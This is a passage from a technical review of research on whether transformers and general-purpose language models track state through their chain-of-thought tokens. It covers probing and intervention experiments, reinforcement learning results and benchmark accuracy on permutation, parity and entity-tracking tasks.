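Only attention can bring the symbol xᵢ to the position where the model uses it, but replacing single attention heads had little effect, so several heads probably do this together. When Zhang and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to xᵢ, the accuracy of a probe for it fell from above 0.9 to nearly zero.

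Zhang and colleagues then examined individual neurons, the hidden units of a feedforward network. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the position's vector, and this raises the scores of some tokens. A5 has 3,600 pairs of a previous state and a symbol, and exactly 60 lead to each next state. For each neuron, they found the 60 pairs on which it contributed most and checked whether those pairs all led to the same state.

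A neuron was assigned to a state if at least a fifth of its pairs (12 of 60) matched that state. This rule assigned 90.0% of the neurons in the last layer, 79.6% in the layer before it and 38.7% in the one before that. In the last layer, 15.5% of the neurons matched perfectly. A random set of 60 pairs would typically have about four matches with its best-fitting state, so the threshold is well above chance.

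The assignment alone doesn't show that neurons are active only for their own state, though. A neuron's contribution to a pair is its activation multiplied by how much its vector raises the score of the state that the pair leads to. A neuron that was equally active on all 3,600 pairs but raised the score of only one state would therefore match perfectly.

Two further measures avoid this problem because they depend only on which neurons are active. Let N and N′ be the sets of active neurons on two prompts. If both prompts lead to the same next state, Zhang and colleagues compute

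compression = |N ∩ N′| / |N ∪ N′|,

and if they lead to different states, they compute

distinction = 1 − |N ∩ N′| / |N ∪ N′|.

For example, the state 52143 followed by the element 43215 gives 53412, and so does the starting state 12345 followed by 53412. If these two prompts each activate 100 neurons and share 95 of them, the compression is 95/105, or about 0.90. A model that simulates an automaton should score close to 1 on both measures, because an automaton treats all histories that end in the same state alike and keeps different states apart. The averages were close to 1 at every step. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on Z60 and A4 × Z5, and in a model about six times larger.

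Zhang and colleagues describe this as a finite automaton inside the transformer, but the match is imperfect. About 80% of the most active neurons in the last layer belonged to the correct state, but these were only about 25% of all the neurons assigned to it. The researchers conclude that the model uses partly different neurons for the same state at different steps. An automaton's state, by contrast, doesn't depend on how many symbols it has read.

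The neurons are also weak evidence of where the state came from. The last layers choose the next token, which is the state, so any accurate model would probably have neurons there that sort prompts by next state, even a model that ignored the chain and computed the state from the input alone.

### Which symbol the model reads

At each step, the model must also fetch the next symbol, and Cabannes and colleagues had earlier described an iteration head that does this. They found its attention pattern in trained models and tested whether the models relied on it. Accuracy stayed perfect when they kept only the attention links that the circuit needs and set the rest to zero. It fell almost to chance when they removed either the first layer's attention to the end marker or the second layer's attention to the i-th symbol.

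Not every model learned this circuit. Working out the number of the current step requires subtracting one position from another, which is difficult if the vectors are short. Some models with short vectors did less of this subtraction by also copying each input symbol to the next position. Each position then held two symbols, so the second layer had to find only every other position.

Cabannes and colleagues found that a one-layer transformer, which is too shallow for the iteration head, could also learn to write correct parity chains. A correct chain therefore doesn't prove that a model uses the two-layer method.

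One experiment compared parity with a task in which the state s and the symbol x give the new state sx + 1 modulo 11. The order of the symbols matters in this task, which rules out many alternative solutions, and models learned the iteration head faster on it than on parity. Models that trained on this task for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) and then switched to parity needed fewer than 30 more epochs to reuse the circuit. Models that started with parity needed about 1,000 epochs to learn it. Order also matters in A5 and S5, so training on them may push models towards the step-by-step method too.

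### Writing a wrong state into the chain

A more direct test of whether a model uses the previous state is to change that state. Zhang and colleagues gave their A5 model a chain with one false state and measured how often it predicted the correct next state. Accuracy fell to 0.017 when the latest state was false, but barely changed when the false state came earlier.

This is strong evidence that the model reads the latest written state and ignores the others. It is less clear what the model does when that state is false. In a group, applying the right update to a wrong state always gives another wrong state, so a model that did this every time would score exactly zero. The measured accuracy of 0.017 is the guessing rate, but a model that faithfully follows the false state would also get this score if the false states were drawn from all 60 elements and so were occasionally correct. Accuracy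 doesn't distinguish these cases, so it would be more useful to compare the model's output with the state that should follow from the false one.

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) tested this on other tasks in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*. They fine-tuned a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to write chains for long multiplication and for finding the best path through a grid of numbers. Then they replaced one intermediate number with a random one and checked whether the final answer changed to match. In one case, changing a carry from 2 to 4 changed the model's answer for 8493 × 7 from 59451 to 59471, which is the result that follows from the new carry.

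The model followed the changed numbers more often on the grids than in multiplication. The most common failures in multiplication were shortcuts. When one factor was 1, the model copied the other factor and ignored the digits it had just written. So the model can ignore a value it wrote when it has an easier way to get the result.

### Recovering from a wrong state

Zhang and colleagues then trained a model on chains in which the latest state was sometimes false. Its accuracy after a false state rose from 0.017 to 0.896, so the model had learned to get the true state from a source other than the latest written state.

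The model probably gets the true state from the position just before the false token. To predict qᵢ₋₁, it runs a pass that ends at the token qᵢ₋₂, and the vectors at that position contain the result. Replacing the written token afterwards doesn't change those vectors, so a later pass can still read the true state from them.

Two experiments support this explanation. At the position of the false token, a probe recovered the false state from every layer up to the last feedforward network, and the correct next state after it. When Zhang and colleagues blocked attention to the position of qᵢ₋₂ in the last layer only, the probe's accuracy on the next state fell from above 0.9 to nearly zero. The same block made little difference to a model trained only on correct chains.

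The blocked position also holds the token qᵢ₋₂, which was correct, so the model could have started from that state and applied two updates at once. This is less likely, because the last feedforward network would then need to handle 216,000 combinations instead of 3,600.

In the retrained model, the written state is no longer the only thing that carries information from one step to the next. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) similarly found that, on school mathematics problems, the hidden states at the tokens of a wrong chain could still lead a model to the right answer.

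This robustness probably doesn't extend to errors in the model's own calculation. The experiment swaps a correct token for a wrong one after the model has done its calculation. If the calculation is wrong, the vector behind the token is likely to contain the same mistake, so reading the vector won't help. Zhang and colleagues did not test this case separately.

### Does the chain arise without being taught?

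Most of these experiments trained models on complete chains, but even those models may not use the chain early in training. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained twelve-layer models to write out steps for tasks such as following a series of relations from one person or place to another. Early in training, the models often gave correct answers after skipping steps or writing steps that contradicted the answer. The steps became consistent with the answers only later.

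Reinforcement learning offers a stricter test because it doesn't have to show the model any steps. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studied it on parity. The models first trained on a mixture of examples, some listing the parity after every bit and the rest giving only the answer. With lists of 50 bits and the parity after every bit shown in 25% of examples, the models were still guessing after more than ten million examples. A short phase of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers then raised accuracy to 100%, and the responses grew from one token to 50.

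The models had already learned to write correct chains before the reinforcement learning began, but they did so only 25% of the time and otherwise guessed the answer. Tsilivis and colleagues tested them by always taking the most likely next token, which produces a chain only if more than about a third of the training examples are long.

A short calculation explains the threshold. Let p be the share of long examples. A long response always starts with the parity of the first bit, and a short response is a guess that starts with the same token half of the time. After that token, the long and short responses have weights p and (1 − p)/2, so the model continues the chain if p > (1 − p)/2, which means p > 1/3.

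Reinforcement learning pushes the share over this threshold. All the long responses earn the reward, but only half of the short ones do. If the model trains on its rewarded responses, the ratio of long to short doubles in each round, so a share of 25% becomes 40% after one round. If only one example in a thousand were long, nine rounds would be enough to pass the threshold, assuming that the model reproduces the new mixture exactly each time. The model already writes the chain in some responses before reinforcement learning, which makes those responses more common.

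Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, come closer to having a model discover the steps itself. In their task, the input lists the links of two separate chains of n points in any order, and the model must name the end of the chain that contains a given starting point. They show that the word problem of S5 reduces to this task, so if TC0 ≠ NC1, no fixed number of steps is enough for every n. The model writes one point after another until it writes the last point of either chain, and it receives a reward only if that point is the correct answer.

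A one-layer transformer with a simplified form of attention provably learns to follow the links one at a time, provided that some training problems start close to the end of a chain. Less direct strategies, such as wandering back and forth along the right chain, could also earn a high reward, but training doesn't settle on them. The training time grows in proportion to n² and is shorter if more of the problems are easy. The trained model also handles starting points further from the end than any in training.

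If training includes no easy problems, so that every problem starts at least some fixed fraction of n away from the end, the model behaves almost as it did before training, even after training for a time exponential in n.

This is because an untrained model often jumps to an unrelated point. After such a jump it is equally likely to finish at either end, so the reward carries no information about its earlier steps. If a model jumps this way at one step in ten, it gets through five steps without a jump 59% of the time, but through 50 steps only 0.5% of the time.

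The proof simplifies the task. The model can write only points, and it starts with a slight preference for moving forwards along a link rather than backwards. The proof also assumes that the training problems are either easy or hard, with none in between. Ran-Milo and colleagues think the proof could drop this last condition, and in their simulations models also learned from problems of intermediate difficulty. The main results held in simulations that started from small random weights.

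The same effect appeared in a language model with three billion parameters that had to solve systems of equations whose variables depend on one another. On test problems of difficulty 15, the model reached 52.9% accuracy after reinforcement learning on that difficulty alone, and 96.2% after training on a mixture of difficulties from 1 to 15. A mixture from 1 to 10 still led to 91.6%, although the model had never trained on anything as hard as the test. Training only on very simple problems failed too.

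Following links is easier than the cup game in one respect, because each point has its own name and appears only once in its chain, so the model can find the next link by matching names, as it can with signposts. In the cup game, it also has to work out which swap comes next. In He and colleagues' reinforcement learning on A5, the models had already practised writing chains, and all the lists had 32 elements. It is an open question whether a reward for the final product alone could teach a model to write running products from scratch, and the results on easy problems suggest that the training would have to include very short lists.

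## Do general-purpose language models track state through their reasoning tokens?

Small transformers that trained on complete lists of A5 products read the latest written state and compute the next one from it. General-purpose language models learn from ordinary text and then practise reasoning on many kinds of problem, so nobody gives them a fixed format for recording states. If they still track state through their chains, researchers should be able to measure three things:

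- The chain gets longer in proportion to the number of updates.
- Accuracy drops when someone cuts the chain short or replaces its contents.
- The states in the chain match the true ones.

Each measurement can be misleading on its own. A chain can grow because the model repeats itself, and removing the chain also removes the sentence that states the answer. Most benchmarks report only final-answer accuracy, which doesn't show whether the model wrote any states.

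### Chains that grow with the task

In an early test of two of the first reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini, Amiri and colleagues found that the chains grew at least in proportion to the length of the input on both parity and multiplication. That agrees with the linear lower bound for hard attention, but a model that uses unnecessary tokens on every symbol would show the same growth. For multiplication, the finding is also consistent with both the shortest chain that Amiri and colleagues constructed for two n-digit numbers, whose length is proportional to n log n, and the method taught in schools, which takes about n² steps. Both models are now about two years old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

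Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, measured how strongly the length of a model's response correlates with the number of updates in the question. A correlation of 1 means that length rises in a straight line with the updates, and 0 means no such relation. They asked each model both for a direct answer and for its reasoning first:

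| Model | Direct answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.91 |

GPT-4o's responses got longer as the number of updates increased, even when the prompt did not ask for reasoning, so it was probably writing out steps anyway. GPT-3.5's responses hardly got longer, even when the prompt asked for reasoning.

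Lee's counts on the room-swapping documents show how many tokens each update adds, which a correlation does not. Between 300 and 1,000 swaps, GPT-6.1 Sol's median rises by about 10 or 11 tokens per additional swap. Naming the occupants of five rooms takes at least five tokens, or about ten with separators. Even the shorter chains were therefore long enough to write out the full state once per swap, although Sol may have recorded only the two people who moved.

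### Objects in boxes and hands

Before reasoning models existed, computational linguists studied the same ability, which they called entity tracking. Later studies followed the design of Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster's *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (2023). Its texts list the contents of several boxes and describe operations that move, add or remove objects. The model then has to say what one of the boxes contains.

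Rezaee and colleagues built three tasks of this kind, each with up to ten updates:

- **LinearWorld.** Three people stand in a line and swap places in pairs. The question is whether one of them is now to the left or right of another.
- **HandSwap.** Three people hold an apple, a banana and nothing, and swap what they hold. The question is what one of them has now.
- **Lights.** Five switches each turn the lights in certain rooms on or off. The question is whether the light in one room is on.

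For each task, they generated 50 sequences of ten updates and asked a question after every update. Every prompt contained one solved example. The table shows the accuracy on HandSwap, where guessing gives about one in three:

| Number of swaps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, direct answer | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| GPT-3.5, reasoning first | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
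| Llama 3 70B, direct answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3 70B, reasoning first | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o, direct answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With 50 questions per cell, differences of about ten percentage points can be chance, but the difference reasoning made for Llama 3 70B is much larger. Without reasoning, it could follow one swap but was guessing after three. With reasoning, it stayed well above chance for all ten. The instruction to reason helped GPT-3.5 only on the first swap, which fits the finding that its responses did not get longer with more updates. GPT-4o's scores are little evidence of what it can do without a chain of thought, since it seems to have written one in both conditions.

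The kind of update mattered too. In Lights, pressing a switch sets a light to on or off regardless of its previous state, so only the last relevant press counts. Without reasoning, Llama 3 70B answered these questions fairly well, with an accuracy of 0.92 after three presses and 0.68 after ten. In a variant of LinearWorld, people walked a given number of units instead of swapping places, and models that struggled with swaps did better. Rezaee and colleagues found that the models often collected all of one person's moves and added them in a single expression, such as 5 + 3 − 2. This is the counting method for commutative groups, which does not work for swaps.

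These tasks are too small to test the theory. The rearrangements of three objects form a solvable group, S3, and ten updates are few enough for a large model to apply one per layer. Llama's failure without reasoning therefore reflects what it learned in training rather than a limit established by any theorem.

### Rotations described in words

A5 is a better test. He and colleagues gave its word problem to four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They represented each of the 60 elements as a named orientation of an object, such as "Upright-North". The prompt gave the starting orientation, a list of n rotations, and the result of applying each rotation in the list to each of the 60 orientations. The models had to name the final orientation. He and colleagues used 200 lists for each length.

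They tested the chains in two ways. In one, they capped the model's reasoning at a set number of tokens, between 0 and 2,048, and then made it answer. In the other, they let it reason for up to 2,048 tokens, replaced the whole chain with the same number of copies of one neutral token, and then made it answer.

Without a chain or with filler, no model scored above 0.030 on A5 at any length. Guessing gives 0.017, and the difference on 200 problems is two or three correct answers. With their chains, the larger models did much better on short lists:

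| Rotations | 4 | 6 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Most tokens available per rotation | 512 | 341 | 256 | 128 |

These models' correct answers all depended on what they wrote. They needed a chain of thought for just four rotations because they had not learned to look up four results in a row within one forward pass. The circuit bounds don't explain this need.

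Chains started to help at a limit of 512 tokens, which is 128 per rotation for lists of four. Writing down four orientations should take a few dozen tokens at most. The models probably used the rest to find entries in the prompt, which contains up to 240 results for four rotations and about 850 for sixteen. The table gives only the maximum per rotation because He and colleagues report the limits they set, not the number of tokens the models used.

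He and colleagues also tried Z60 and A4 × Z5, keeping the names and prompts the same and changing only the results of the rotations. They had expected filler to barely lower the models' accuracy on these solvable groups, but with filler the models again did no better than guessing. The models' chains of thought also helped no more on these groups than on A5. With eight rotations, Qwen3-32B scored 0.29 on A5, 0.24 on A4 × Z5 and 0.14 on Z60. They conclude that the models worked through the list and did not use the shortcut. But the prompt makes the shortcut very hard to see, because to add modulo 60, a model would first have to work out from the list of results which number each orientation stands for.

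A parity test raises some doubt about the procedure. The prompt described a coin that someone flips or leaves alone at each step. Qwen3-32B was right 64% of the time after four steps and 91% after sixteen, while Qwen3-14B fell from 99% to 51%. It is hard to see why a model would find four steps harder than sixteen, or about as hard as four rotations in A5. Some of the errors may come from forcing the model to complete a fixed phrase with its answer, in which case the A5 scores with chain of thought are also too low.

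He and colleagues also interfered with chains on mathematics problems, using Qwen3-32B and three smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Replacing the chain with filler cost the four models between 0.52 and 0.60 of accuracy on a set of 500 problems, and it cost Qwen3-32B 0.82 on the 2024 AIME competition. When they kept only the first part of Qwen3-32B's chains on that competition, its accuracy closely followed how often the correct answer had already appeared:

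| Share of the chain kept | Answer already in the text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.158 | 0.133 |
| 50% | 0.383 | 0.333 |
| 75% | 0.683 | 0.600 |

The answer therefore emerges gradually over the chain, and the model rarely finishes the remaining work by itself. Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain changed accuracy by at most 0.045, because the model only needs to find the sentence that states the answer. These results don't show whether the model computed each step from the one before, because the correct intermediate states of these problems are unknown.

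### Checking the written states

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) compared the states that language models wrote for permutations with the known correct states. They tested twelve models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found that accuracy fell below 50% at a depth between 19 and 31 steps. They attribute this to attention spreading out as a chain gets longer, and argue that models should hand such tasks to an external program.

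Their main task, however, requires the model to find a list of swaps of neighbouring objects that turns a given starting arrangement into a given target. This is not quite state tracking, because the model can fail by choosing a bad swap even if it tracks every state perfectly. In the comparison condition, the model could call a solver that returns such a list, so the 76–94% accuracy there mostly measures how well models pass on a ready-made solution.

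Depth in this task is the smallest number of swaps that solves the puzzle, which is at most 28 for eight objects. The deeper puzzles therefore use twelve or sixteen objects, so longer lists come with larger states.

Guo and colleagues also measured state tracking by prompting the models to write the state after every swap and comparing these states with the ones the model's own swaps would produce. The share of correct states that appeared in the model's text was 0.89 for puzzles of depth 5, 0.59 for depth 20 and 0.07 for depth 50, so on the longest puzzles the written states rarely matched the moves.

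In another of their tasks, which is much closer to the cup game, the model simulates an automaton with 4 to 16 states on 10 to 100 symbols. GPT-4o was right 31% of the time and o3-mini 45%, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell below 50% at about 21 symbols.

Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 solved puzzles raised its accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which Guo and colleagues see as a sign of an architectural ceiling. Other experiments contradict a ceiling near 30 steps. Four-layer transformers trained by He and colleagues wrote 128 correct running products in A5, and both of Lee's models correctly followed 1,000 swaps in all five documents of that length. The limit of 19 to 31 steps describes twelve models from 2024 and 2025, under one kind of prompt. Guo and colleagues also capped visible output at 8,192 tokens and did not record how often models reached the cap. Models probably reached it rarely,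 since the study excluded only 12 of 2,880 failed responses because of the cap or a timeout.

### Overwriting, incrementing and swapping over long inputs

StateBench, the benchmark from *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, covers much longer inputs, with up to 64,000 assignments to between 2 and 16 variables. Each problem starts as a sequence that mixes constant assignments with swaps, which use a temporary variable: copy a to the temporary variable, copy c to a, then copy the temporary variable to c. The researchers turn this sequence into three easier ones:

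- For self-referential updates, they replace each copy with an increment, such as x = x + 5 modulo a fixed number.
- For overwriting, they replace each copy with the value that it would have copied.
- For the easiest version, they replace every assignment with the variable's initial value, so nothing ever changes.

All four versions have the same number of variables and assignments, so differences in accuracy come from the kind of update. Each problem also appears in six forms, including program code, spreadsheet cells, people moving between rooms, and numbers hidden in unrelated prose.

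Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna had to write out the final state themselves. All four did well on the two easier versions, but on increments and swaps their accuracy fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

Increments are only addition, which a constant-depth circuit can do, yet they proved about as hard for these models as swaps. The models' difficulties therefore fall closer to the division between overwriting and counting that Amiri and colleagues found for hard attention, and don't follow the one between solvable and non-solvable groups. Sensitivity, the share of steps at which changing a variable would affect the final output, shows the same split, with a median of 0.08 for the two easier versions and about 0.75 for the two harder ones. Short Python programs from an existing benchmark, CruxEval, cluster at both ends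 of this scale, so real code contains both kinds of problem.

The results don't show whether the models tried to track the state in their reasoning. The researchers describe them as reasoning models but don't report the reasoning setting, the output limit or the number of tokens generated. A model that answered immediately would be expected to fail on these inputs, and so would one that wrote a few hundred tokens of reasoning about thousands of assignments.

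The median StateBench problem with swaps has about 25 tokens per assignment, and the longest problems have about 15. At those densities, a 10,000-token input contains about 400 to 700 assignments, and a 64,000-token input contains about 2,600 to 4,300. If a model used 28 reasoning tokens per update, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did in Lee's test, it would use roughly 70,000 to 120,000 reasoning tokens on the longer input.

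The two models that followed 1,000 swaps in Lee's tests are close relatives of two StateBench models, and both wrote more than 15,000 tokens to do it, which makes the missing token counts more important. StateBench is harder, with up to sixteen variables, a temporary variable in every swap and, in some versions, unrelated text in between. But the contrast suggests that at least some of the failures came from models that wrote too little.

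### Why accuracy falls as lists get longer

Besides having too few tokens, a model may fail because it makes occasional mistakes that add up or because it loses its place in the input.

The effect of occasional mistakes is easy to calculate. If a model applies each update correctly with probability p, and a wrong state never recovers, it gets n updates right with probability pⁿ:

| Accuracy per update | 10 updates | 100 updates | 1,000 updates |
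|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

A model that gets each update right 99% of the time will usually complete ten updates without error, but almost never a thousand. A sharp fall in accuracy at some length therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has reached a limit.

The same formula works backwards. Qwen3-32B's score of 0.62 on four rotations corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.89 per rotation, or one mistake in nine. For the 14-, 8- and 4-billion-parameter models, the figure is about 0.82, 0.73 and 0.59. If the rate stayed the same for longer lists, Qwen3-14B would score 0.30 on six rotations and 0.20 on eight. It actually scored 0.26 and 0.17, which is close enough given only 200 lists. Qwen3-32B fits less well:

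| Rotations | 6 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from 0.62 on four rotations | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Measured | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.075 | 0.04 |

A constant error rate cannot by itself explain the largest model's results on the longer lists, and the limit of 2,048 tokens is a likely cause. The newer Qwen3.8-27B needed about 240 tokens per event on Lee's S5 task. At that rate, 2,048 tokens would run out after eight or nine events, which is about where Qwen3-32B's accuracy collapses. This evidence is only suggestive, since the model and task are different.

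The best current models make far fewer mistakes. To have at least a 5% chance of getting five documents of 1,000 swaps all right, a model must make less than about one mistake per 1,700 swaps. In StateBench, an error rate of about one in 130 would reduce accuracy to about 5% at 400 assignments, but one in 1,400 would be enough at 4,300 assignments. If the models failed only towards the upper end of the range, a small error rate could explain the failures without any shortage of tokens. If they failed near 10,000 input tokens, their error rate was more than ten times the highest rate consistent with Lee's results for related models.

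Guo and colleagues argue that the error rate per step rises along the chain. For GPT-4o, they estimate that it starts at about 2% and increases by 0.1 percentage points with each step. This formula predicts an accuracy of at most 35% at depth 30, compared with a measured 34%, whereas a constant 2% error rate would give about 55%. They fitted the formula to the same data, so the close match is expected. The deeper puzzles also had more objects to track, so the increase could come from larger states rather than longer chains.

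It is harder to tell from accuracy alone when a model has lost its place. On StateBench, two open models with seven billion parameters did much better when the variables appeared in prose than when the same updates appeared as spreadsheet instructions, so the difference must come from how the models read them. In experiments by Kraus and colleagues, prompting models to number their steps also helped on S5. The frontier models' success with overwritten variables does not rule out this problem, because a model can find a variable's last value by searching for its name once. To follow swaps, it has to find the next instruction hundreds or thousands of times without skipping any.

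The first wrong state in each chain would distinguish the three explanations. A model that has too few tokens stops early or skips many updates at once. A model that makes a calculation error writes the wrong state after the right instruction, and one that loses its place writes a state that would be right for a different instruction.

Guo and colleagues came closest to this when they classified failed responses. In 35% of them the model mixed up parts of the state, in 27% it applied a swap incorrectly, in 21% it stopped too early, in 11% it looped, and in 6% it invented states. But the models in that test chose their own swaps, so they could not make the error of losing track of their position in a given list.
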